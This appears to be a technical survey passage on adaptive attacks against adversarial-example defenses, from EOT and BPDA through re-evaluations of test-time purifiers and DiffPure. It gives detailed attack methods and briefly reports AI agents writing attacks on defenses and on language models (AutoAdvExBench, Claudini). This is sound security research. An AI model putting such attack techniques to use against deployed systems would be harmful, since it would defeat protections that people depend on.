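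Against a very random defense, though, standard EOT may not be enough. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* also built a successor to BaRT, tuned to be as robust as possible. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, standard EOT left it at 70.8% accuracy, and an improved attack left it at 6.3%. The improved attack averages the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, which makes the gradient less noisy, and it uses momentum from earlier steps. It also gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's skip connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers. Without momentum, accuracy stayed at 51%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy leveled off, so a short run would still have overstated the defense's robustness.

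Averaging gradients over more random draws doesn't help if the average points in the wrong direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied defenses that pick one of several networks at random for each input. With two networks, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Suppose the input has two coordinates, u and v, and one network fails once u passes 1 and the other once v passes 1, each with probability one half of being picked. The attacker starts at (0, 0) and may move a straight-line distance of 1.2. Moving only u to 1.2 fools the first network, so the attack succeeds in half of all runs. Following the average gradient moves the input along the diagonal to about (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither network.

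Real networks showed the same weakness. A pair of CIFAR-10 networks had 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the average loss, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Ten random restarts, a standard way to strengthen PGD, left the pair's accuracy slightly higher, because a larger average loss did not mean more mistakes. Dbouk and Shanbhag used an attack that goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if average accuracy doesn't rise. It cut the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below the single network's 45.7%.

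The attack's objective can be wrong in other ways. One defense adds noise to an input and flags the input as adversarial if the model's scores shift too much. Its evaluation combined PGD with EOT, and the detector still caught most attacks, because PGD drives the model's confidence far above what is normal for a clean image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports an attack that uses EOT to match the scores of a clean image from another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the attack images.

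Yuezhang and Wei point out that EOT optimizes against the average of many random draws, while a purifier that uses a single draw produces its image from one the attacker hasn't seen. They therefore regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack. In their tests, the EOT gradient matched the gradient of a particular draw only slightly better than the gradient of another single draw did.

### Long loops

If a defense runs the same operation 40 times, the chain rule gives its derivative as a product of 40 derivatives, one per iteration. That product is 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013 if each iteration multiplies a change in its input by 0.8, and 1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1,470 if each multiplies it by 1.2.

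The small value stops PGD only if the gradient rounds to zero, as in the scaling example, which can happen in longer loops. With the large value, linear extrapolation predicts that changing a pixel by 1/255, the smallest possible change, would change the loop's output by about 5.8, although a pixel's entire range is 1. The gradient may therefore be correct at x and still poorly predict what happens one step away.

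The direct approach is to unroll the loop, treating its iterations as the layers of one very deep network and backpropagating through all of them. This gives the true gradient when every iteration is differentiable and the numbers stay in a reasonable range. The backward pass needs the results of each iteration, which takes too much memory for large purifiers, so attacks on diffusion models use special methods to reduce memory use.

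Unrolling worked poorly against Defense-GAN. The defense runs gradient descent to find a code z whose generated image G(z) is close to the input, then classifies G(z). Its inventors unrolled that search and allowed perturbations of any size, but caused errors on at most 30% of images. An attacker with no size limit could submit a picture of something else, so the attack was clearly failing.

Athalye and colleagues first avoided the loop by searching over the codes directly. A perfect version of the defense would leave any image that G produces unchanged, so the attacker has to differentiate through G only once. This search always found an adversarial image, at an average distance about 1.46 times that needed to fool the undefended classifier. But the real defense finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors shifted these images away from the ones the attacker had chosen. BPDA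 on the actual system succeeded 45% of the time. Some of Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy therefore came from errors in its own search, so that figure is not a settled measure of robustness.

The PixelDefend paper had ruled out an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA with the identity avoids both problems by treating the defense's loop as the identity function in the backward pass, and it lowered accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. This approximation becomes less accurate as a loop gets longer and changes the image more, and Croce and colleagues warn that it can be weak against procedures with many iterations.

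One of their two other remedies was to shorten the loop while building the attack and restore it for the test. If each iteration scales the gradient by 0.8 or 1.2, five iterations scale it by 0.33 or 2.5, which is harmless. Against a purifier that takes 20 steps, they computed perturbations on a 5-step version. They combined this with BPDA, so the shorter loop mainly reduced the computation the attack needed. The perturbation must also work on the full loop, and it may not if the later iterations do something the early ones don't.

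The other remedy uses the images that the purifier produces along the way. If these are x₁ to x_K, the identity uses only the base model's gradient at the last one. The attacker can average over all of them instead:

(1/K) · [∇L(f(x₁), y) + … + ∇L(f(x_K), y)].

Averaging the gradients along the purifier's path is meant to push the whole path toward the wrong class, so that the purifier has no good image to stop at. On one defense, this reduced accuracy to below 4%. But the average is an approximation, because it ignores how a change in x alters the path. If the loop is differentiable and short enough, the real gradient is the safer choice. For one ten-step purifier, the inventors had treated the loop as the identity when computing gradients, although nothing in the loop required it. Croce and colleagues used true gradients and 200 draws per step, and measured less than half the reported accuracy.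 When none of these gradients work, an attacker can use methods that need only the system's outputs, or perturbations made against another model.

### The warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is struggling with bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
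- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation bound doesn't make the attack more successful.

Perturbations made on a different model reduced the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack in the defense's original evaluation had left it at 80%. A result like this is strong evidence that the white-box attack is broken. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the attack works, and Athalye and colleagues cautioned that such warning signs might not cover every case.

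*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of papers that took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense didn't depend on gradient obfuscation. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that passed all five checks. It adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. On 100 ImageNet classes at a bound of 2/255, an adversarially trained network had 65.4% accuracy under PGD without the noise and 70.3% with it. When the attack averaged over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.7%. At 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy by almost 10 points under the original attack, but it lowered accuracy by more than 6 points under the averaged one.

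A defense can pass because all five signs compare weak attacks with one another and appear when the gradient is nearly useless. A gradient whose sign is right 54% of the time is poor, but an attack that follows it still improves with more steps and a larger bound, and it easily beats random sampling. The evaluator therefore sees an attack that seems to work properly but is much weaker than it could be.

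Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the test, but acknowledge that even this may not catch everything. It would miss the random pair of networks, for example, since PGD with an exact average left the pair's accuracy 20 points too high. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist of common evaluation mistakes and describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

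Some papers still argue that a defense doesn't obfuscate gradients because the usual signs are missing. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that transferred attacks had hardly any effect on an object detector while white-box attacks had a large one, and calls this inconsistent with obfuscated gradients. It has other evidence that the gradients carry information, and they probably do. But a better attack could still exist, and the paper leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. *DRIFT* (2025) attacks its defense with BPDA and EOT together, which leaves 60.19% accuracy on one network under PGD and 58.73% under AutoAttack. These results are more informative than missing signs, but they depend on the quality of BPDA's stand-in and the number of EOT draws. For example, BaRT appeared 15 points more robust when the attack used the identity as the stand-in than when it used exact gradients.

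A more direct check is to monitor the attack while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators of trouble in the optimization, each with a suggested fix, and tests them on more than 15 models. Such tools can find a malfunctioning attack, but an attack that optimizes the wrong objective may still run without trouble, as PGD did on the random pair.

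A clean checklist shows only that the attack isn't obviously broken, and the reported accuracy is still an upper bound. It is more useful to know whether the evaluators used exact gradients where these exist, whether they compared several stand-ins where they don't, and whether accuracy had stopped falling as they added draws and steps. Even a tailored attack may miss weaknesses in the defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using well-known techniques, although nearly all of them had already faced attacks tailored to them by their inventors.

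## Nine image defenses attacked as whole systems

Croce and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on every input. Six had appeared at major conferences, one at a workshop and two only as preprints. Seven purify the image and two adjust the model's internal signals. Seven of the nine rely on an extra network. They left out defenses that only add randomness, and older ones that others had already examined.

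The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 images and a bound of 8/255 for every defense except closed-loop control. Its inventors had reported only 11% accuracy at that bound, so Croce and colleagues tested it at 2/255, where the inventors had made their strongest claim. They usually attacked with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that tunes its own step size, and added BPDA or EOT where needed. The last three columns give robust accuracy.

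| Defense | What it does with each input | Inference time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Lets the image's features flow toward a stable state | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Adds corrections to each layer's signals | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
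| Anti-Adversary | Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Manifold transformation | Takes one step toward what a trained discriminator rates as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier | Takes ten steps that lower an attack detector's score | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
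| Contrastive reversal | Restores the image's expected similarity to altered copies of itself | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purification | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Inference time is relative to the base model. Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% for closed-loop control on their own reproduction of the defense, because its inventors had published neither their trained models nor all of their settings. The inventors had reported 50%.

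### How the scores fell

Closed-loop control assumes that an adversarial image pushes a network's signals further from normal with each layer. The defense adds a correction to every layer's output. It uses a few steps of gradient descent to find corrections that bring the signals closer to a simplified description of normal ones.

The inventors had computed their attacks on the base model alone and replayed them on the defended one. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, because the attacker would have to push all the corrections toward zero and because gradients through the optimization were too hard to compute. But the attacker doesn't need to push the corrections toward zero, since the corrected network can also give wrong answers. Nor does the attacker need gradients through the optimization. The defense adds its corrections to the signals after finding them, so the attacker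 can run the real defense, hold the corrections fixed and differentiate only the final pass through the network. With the same 20-step PGD, this cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and AutoPGD lowered it to 5.6%.

Self-supervised purification makes two randomly altered copies of the image and changes the image to make the classifier's outputs for the copies agree. It tries eleven limits on the size of the change, with five steps for each, and keeps the result with the least disagreement. This objective is weak because the outputs can also agree on a wrong label. The reported 51.02% came from a one-step attack on the base model. That attack often did better than PGD in the original evaluation, which is a warning sign that PGD was not working well. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradient over the purifier's intermediate images and ran the attack for 1,000 iterations, which lowered the figure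 to 3.7%.

Score-based purification adds random noise to the image, removes it in ten steps with a generative model, repeats this ten times, and averages the classifier's probabilities. Its inventors had unnecessarily treated the purification loop as the identity function when computing gradients. An attack using the real gradients reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

Contrastive reversal relies on a network that represents altered copies of the same image similarly and different images differently. An attack disturbs this pattern, and the defense changes the image over 40 steps to restore it. The inventors again tested their defense with attacks made against the base model. They measured 63.83% accuracy under a single 200-step attack but 67.79% under AutoAttack, which should have been stronger.

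### Attacks that were mostly clean images

The odd result arises because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original, unperturbed image when it fails to fool the model or when the model already gets the image wrong. This is harmless when the evaluator scores the same model, since a failed attack counts as a correct answer. But it invalidates a replay on a different model, because some of the replayed images are unperturbed.

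Suppose a base model labels 85 of 100 images correctly, and AutoAttack fools it on 31 of those. AutoAttack then returns 31 adversarial images and 69 clean ones. The evaluator runs the defended model on all 100 and reports the result as accuracy under attack. But the clean images include the 54 on which AutoAttack failed, and the defended model will label nearly all of those correctly. Any of the 31 adversarial images it labels correctly add to its score. The defense will almost always seem to help, especially when the base model is robust, because then most of the images are clean.

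Even failed perturbations are worth replaying because they usually leave the image close to the decision boundary, where a defense that slightly shifts the image or the boundary may cause a misclassification. A small shift can also undo a successful perturbation, since AutoAttack doesn't optimize for higher confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one.

Croce and colleagues therefore kept the highest-loss perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the base model. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on replayed AutoAttack images and 52.2% on the highest-loss images, compared with 53.9% for its base model. The 52.2% figure still comes from an attack on the base model alone, so an end-to-end attack might reduce it further.

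The effects of the two mistakes can be measured separately for HD. On one base model with 63.0% accuracy, HD had 69.2% accuracy when the replay included clean images and 65.9% when every image was perturbed. Its accuracy fell to 61.0% when the attack also took the defense into account. Replaying clean images therefore added 3.3 points to HD's accuracy, and ignoring the defense added another 4.9.

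Against contrastive reversal, a proper replay left accuracy at 63.9%, close to the lowest figure its inventors had found. Attacking the whole system with BPDA and 16 random draws per step lowered accuracy to 58.4%, a point below the base model. When Croce and colleagues fixed the defense's random numbers, accuracy dropped to 56.4%, so randomness seems to account for about two points of the remaining accuracy.

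The published code draws its comparison images from the same batch that the attacker has perturbed, which could weaken the defense. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that hid the comparison images from the attacker, but it didn't beat the base model either, even under attacks transferred from that model.

### What the defenses added

Five of the nine defenses had an adversarially trained base model, and none of them improved on it. Anti-Adversary matched its base model's accuracy. The other four scored lower than their base models, by 1.0 point for contrastive reversal, 1.7 for SODEF, 2.0 for HD and 5.5 for AID-Purifier. SODEF was tested on 1,000 images, so 1.7 points is 17 images, and the smaller differences may not mean much. The lower scores also don't strictly prove harm, because the base model's true accuracy could be lower than its measured accuracy. But that search gap is probably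 small, because gradient attacks work well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The gains in the original papers were probably all search gap.

A purifier can do damage because it changes the image too. HD may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the same limit the attacker has. If an image is already near the decision boundary, the defense can push it across, and an attacker who knows the defense can look for inputs where this happens.

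The four defenses with weak base models, however, still scored higher than their base models after re-evaluation. Closed-loop control gained 5.6 points, self-supervised purification 3.7, manifold transformation 4.9 and score-based purification 33.7. For three of these, the base model's accuracy under attack is 0.0%. That figure is exact because the attack found a failing input for every image. The defended model's accuracy is only an upper bound, so part of each gain may be due to the attack missing inputs that would make the defended model fail.

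Score-based purification has the only large gain, and there is some reason to doubt that all of it is real. The attack on it used only ten steps, while the attack on BaRT's successor needed more than a thousand. Some of the 33.7% may well come from a real increase in the margin. Even so, adversarial training does better without the extra computation, with SODEF's base model reaching 53.9%.

AID-Purifier shows more clearly how a defense's gain shrinks under stronger attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, its base model had 10.5% accuracy at a bound of 12/255. The defended model had 62.0% under replayed attacks, 29.1% under an attack on the whole system, and 25.0% when that attack ran for 1,000 iterations with ten restarts. Croce and colleagues reached more than 40% with standard adversarial training.

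The base model used with manifold transformation was much less robust than it first appeared. It had 65.40% accuracy under one 100-step attack but 7.7% under AutoPGD with better-chosen losses. Attacks replayed from it were also weaker than attacks replayed from a different network, which suggested that its gradients were poor. The defense is a single differentiable step, so AutoPGD could attack it directly, and with 100 restarts it reduced accuracy from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

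Croce and colleagues called the results disappointing but still thought that test-time defenses could bring large gains in robustness. They suggested that the extra computation might become an advantage if it forced even more computation on the attacker. That would make adversarial examples slower to find without increasing the margin, and it's hard to achieve with a slow defense alone. If every attack step runs the defense once, a defense that is 518 times slower makes the attack 518 times slower, but it also slows the defender by the same factor on every ordinary input. To slow the attacker more than the defender, the defense would have to increase the number of steps or draws that an attack needs.

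### Training against the whole system

Another response is to adversarially train the defense on attacks against the composed classifier. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* did this in 2021 for networks that clean an image in one pass. Such networks usually learn from adversarial images made against the base model alone. In the paper's tests, placing three of them in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models could reduce accuracy under white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues later found the same pattern in HD and AID-Purifier.

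Retraining the cleaning networks on attacks against the full system made them clearly more robust, but the attacks still did some damage. The paper's full method therefore also changes the training attack, which now disturbs an internal layer's signals as much as it can rather than aiming for a wrong label. The cleaning network learns to keep those signals close to those from a clean image. Another loss term keeps the cleaned image close to the original, so the same network can work with other base models. The base model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

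This reduced the damage for several base models and for types of attack that the training hadn't included. The gain was smaller than the one Yao and colleagues got by adversarially training a classifier over several crops, but the method addresses the right function. It is also practical because the cleaning network needs only one pass. Training a purifier that takes 518 times as long as its base model in the same way would slow each step of every training attack by about that factor. A defense that learns from a weak attack may resist only that attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.

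### Ensemble everything everywhere

Later defenses have had similar problems. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions as input. It makes a separate prediction from many of the network's layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers, and finally takes each class's third-highest score across the layers. This is meant to prevent an attacker who fools one or two layers from changing the result.

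The defense appeared to have 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the attacker aimed for "cat". Robust models often behave this way, so these changes looked like independent evidence of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested whether the original attack could reliably find failing inputs. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have a failing input nearby, then ran the attack on this modified model. The attack found one only 60% of the time. This test is valuable because it measures the search gap directly, though on a different model from the one of interest.

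They then built a stronger attack in stages and tested each on 100 images at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, replayed on the real defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

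The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. CrossMax takes each class's score from one layer at a time, so the gradient probably leaves out most of the network and changes abruptly whenever the ranking of the layers changes. The version that averages has the same layers and mostly the same weaknesses, but its loss is smoother.

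This goes against the usual advice to run the real defense in the forward pass, so it is worth trying the attack both ways.

Taking the better of two attacks for each image reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. About 51 of the 61.8 points that AutoAttack left on CIFAR-10 were therefore search gap, meaning that adversarial images existed but AutoAttack didn't find them. The recognizable perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, as they had been for ME-Net, an earlier defense with low robustness.

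The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 bound from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. An attack that exceeds its bound can push measured accuracy below the true value, so measured accuracy can be trusted as an upper bound only if someone has checked the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and corrected the results. They now save the finished images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defense.

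Fort also measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that combined all 54 layers. This is consistent with the 13.6% because the models differ and both figures are upper bounds.

Fort also objected that if an attack changes what people see, the model's new label is arguably not a mistake. When Fort showed a lecture audience two successful attacks, a house that the model now labeled a road and a sea that it labeled a mountain, most people agreed with the model. But the audience judged only two images, with a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

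Bugs can also favor the defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found an error in the evaluation code of Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference. Fixing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Its developers changed the defense three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version by changing a single line or adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

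### Newer defenses and automated attacks

In evaluations from 2026, defenses still do much worse when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image cleaning for AI agents that shop on web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the same knowledge reduced accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide. The attack also averaged only two draws of the noise per step, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

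Hiding which purifier a defense uses may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) built attacks on a single purifier and found that they also worked on others with quite different designs. These attacks are replayed on the other purifiers, but unlike attacks built on the bare model, they were already optimized to work despite purification.

Some defenders have become more careful about what they claim. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes SAFER, which adapts a model using several randomly altered views of each input. Its main tests replay attacks from an unrelated model. The paper also tries an EOT attack on the random views, under which SAFER's weighting of the views did no better than a simple average. It claims robustness only to replayed black-box attacks and calls robustness to an attacker who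 knows the defense an open problem. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies purification by image compression, criticizes earlier work for claiming robustness without building an attack tailored to the defense.

Tailored attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations persist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can write these attacks. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The best combination of agents broke 37% of defenses that used researchers' original code, and 87% of defenses rewritten as teaching exercises. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the defenses in original code as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (30% against 13%), but only slightly more of the exercises (79% against 75%). Much stronger models have come out since these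 mid-2025 tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defenses with public code. Only 46 of these could be made to run, and the rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The collection contains 51 implementations from those papers and 24 exercises from a Google course. It covers many kinds of defense, not only those that act at test time. A successful attack on one of them doesn't settle whether the original defense works, since the collection may use a simplified version or poor settings. Published attacks on some of the defenses could also have been in a model's training data, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much at the time.

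Agents have also started to invent attacks instead of only adapting known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models. Three of the four AI models tested as the agent wrote algorithms that beat the best tuned version of an existing method.

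## Diffusion purification and the cost of a full gradient

The only large gain that remained after Croce and colleagues' re-evaluation came from a purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, developed this idea into DiffPure, which many later purifiers extend. They attacked the whole system with gradients instead of replaying attacks on the base model, and reported higher robust accuracy than the best adversarial training. Later attacks with better gradients lowered the reported accuracy by about a third.

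### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure uses a diffusion model already trained on clean images and leaves the classifier unchanged. It handles each input in three steps:

1. Scale the image x down slightly and add random noise ε, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The defender chooses how far to go, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise increases.
2. Run the reverse process, which calls the diffusion network many times. Each call removes a little noise, and the standard sampler also adds a little fresh noise.
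3. Give the result to the base model, which labels it.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to a tenth of the way through the model's time range, where α is about 0.9, then removes it in 100 steps. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by at most about 0.06.

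Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise is added, but their theorem doesn't quantify the similarity at the noise level the defender chooses. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the attacker's perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound is smallest when no noise is added, so it accounts for the damage purification does to the image but not for its benefit.

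A simplified denoiser shows where the benefit could come from. Suppose that clean images vary along some direction according to a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation s. The best estimate of the clean value then keeps this fraction of any change the attacker made in that direction:

αs² / (αs² + 1 − α).

With α = 0.9, the denoiser keeps 90% of the change if s is 1 but only 8% if s is 0.1. It suppresses changes that natural images rarely show and preserves those that distinguish one natural image from another. If the base model's nearest failing inputs lie mostly in the suppressed directions, the composed classifier's robust margin grows. With much more noise, at α = 0.4, the two fractions drop to 40% and 0.7%. The denoiser removes even more of the attack, but it also removes most of the information the classifier uses.

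Experiments show a similar trade-off. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding more noise steadily lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy and raised its robust accuracy. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) preferred a moderate amount, because too much noise hurt clean accuracy and too little made the attack easier. Response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggest that purifiers more often smooth or redirect a perturbation than reverse it. This agrees with Yuezhang and Wei's finding that purification shrinks the differences between neighboring images without returning those images to the original.

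### Why the gradient is expensive

Each denoising step calls a network with tens of layers, so 100 steps form a network thousands of layers deep. Backpropagating through all of it takes memory proportional to the number of steps. Kang and colleagues also note that the long loop can make gradients vanish or explode, and that the random noise makes them vary between runs.

BPDA that approximates the defense with the identity function avoids the memory problem and works fairly well against blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image. As *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out, diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity is a poor approximation. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under this attack in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

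Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It treats the denoising loop as a continuous process described by a differential equation, and gets the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input. The solver recomputes the path as it goes, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but the defense takes a finite number of steps and the solver makes numerical errors, so the gradient can belong to a somewhat different path from the one the image took. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

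Lee and Kim computed the attack on a shortened loop, which they called a surrogate, much as Croce and colleagues had done with another purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and a loop of ten steps, for example, fits in memory where a loop of 100 doesn't. Under PGD with EOT, the defense's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The attack was therefore much stronger with the exact gradient of the shortened loop than with an inaccurate gradient of the full one.

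With surrogate gradients, robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, which may be a chance error when the defense is random.

Lee and Kim also found inflated scores for defenses that don't use diffusion purification. Croce and colleagues had attacked SODEF, a stabilizing defense, only through its base model. Backpropagating through the whole system left SODEF with 49.28% accuracy, below the base model's 53.69%. The accuracy of DISCO, which cleans images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0.00%.

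### Recomputing the path one segment at a time

Kang and colleagues' segment-wise method differentiates the full loop. The attacker first runs the defense and stores only the image after each step. Then, starting from the last step, the attacker reruns one step, backpropagates through it, discards its internal results and moves on to the step before. Memory holds only one step's computation at a time, but the attacker has to run the defense a second time. The method is a form of gradient checkpointing, a general technique for saving memory, and its gradient is exact if the rerun matches the original run.

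DiffAttack combines this with an extra loss. At several noise levels, it compares the image while noise is being added with the image while noise is being removed, and pushes the two apart. The loss gives the attacker a signal from partway through the loop, where the gradient has fewer steps over which to vanish.

DiffPure's drop from 70.64% to 46.88% under DiffAttack seems to come from the attack's extra loss rather than its segment-wise backpropagation. According to *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure. Kang and colleagues had designed the segment-wise algorithm mainly for purifiers that work in discrete steps, where the adjoint method doesn't apply. Kassis and colleagues later reached 48.05% with checkpointed gradients and standard AutoAttack, so an attacker with accurate gradients may not need the extra loss.

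All the results below are for DiffPure in front of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each final image passed through the defense once.

| Gradient | Attack | Accuracy left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | BPDA | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
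| Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint, with the extra loss | AutoAttack | 46.88% | Kang and colleagues |
| Checkpointed | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 48.05% | Kassis and colleagues |

The last three results in the table differ by less than two points. The studies used different samples of images, so these differences are too small to rank the attacks.

Li and colleagues combined checkpointed full gradients with a longer attack of 200 PGD steps, averaging 20 draws per step. They measured 45.83% robust accuracy on 512 images, and reported 71.29% for the original evaluation and 51.13% for Lee and Kim's attack. The last two figures differ from those for WideResNet-28-10, so Li and colleagues probably used another base model, and their 45.83% should be compared with those two figures rather than with the table. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64%, and doubling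 the number of steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had stopped improving.

Their paper also proposes a defense that retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. On average, it scored 4.4 points higher than DiffPure.

### Exact gradients with errors in them

Kassis and colleagues examined earlier code for checkpointed gradients and found that the gradients were often wrong. An attack by Liu and colleagues that was also supposed to use full gradients had left DiffPure at 62.11%, 14 points above the 48.05% in the table.

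When a checkpointed attack reruns a denoising step, it has to call the diffusion network at exactly the same time value as before. Rounding can prevent this, because a widely used software library stores the value in a different numerical format from the one the rerun may use. The small differences build up over the loop, and in a test on one image at DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks had this problem, though they infer it from the library those attacks probably used.

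Another problem arises with guided purifiers, which use the original input to steer each denoising step. The input then affects the result through the guidance at every step as well as through the starting image, and earlier attacks left out the guidance paths. A guided purifier called MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, so the input can affect the output only through the guidance. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. When the attack included the missing paths, a majority vote over 128 draws classified 25.78% of images correctly.

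Kassis and colleagues found that the variation between repeated gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 draws, while earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20. Li and colleagues gained nothing from going beyond 20, perhaps because 200 PGD steps already average over a lot of noise.

### One draw, ten draws or a vote

DiffPure normally purifies an image once and returns the label. Scoring the final attacked image once imitates this, but a borderline image can pass or fail by chance. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that such scoring understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again. For example, a spammer can retry many times and needs to succeed only once.

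Kassis and colleagues compared two rules for counting an attack as successful, using the larger WideResNet-70-16, again at 8/255, with 256 images. Their AutoAttack ran for up to 100 iterations with exact gradients and ten draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% when a wrong label on any of ten draws, at any iteration, counted as a success, and 39.45% when the attack had to change the majority label among ten draws.

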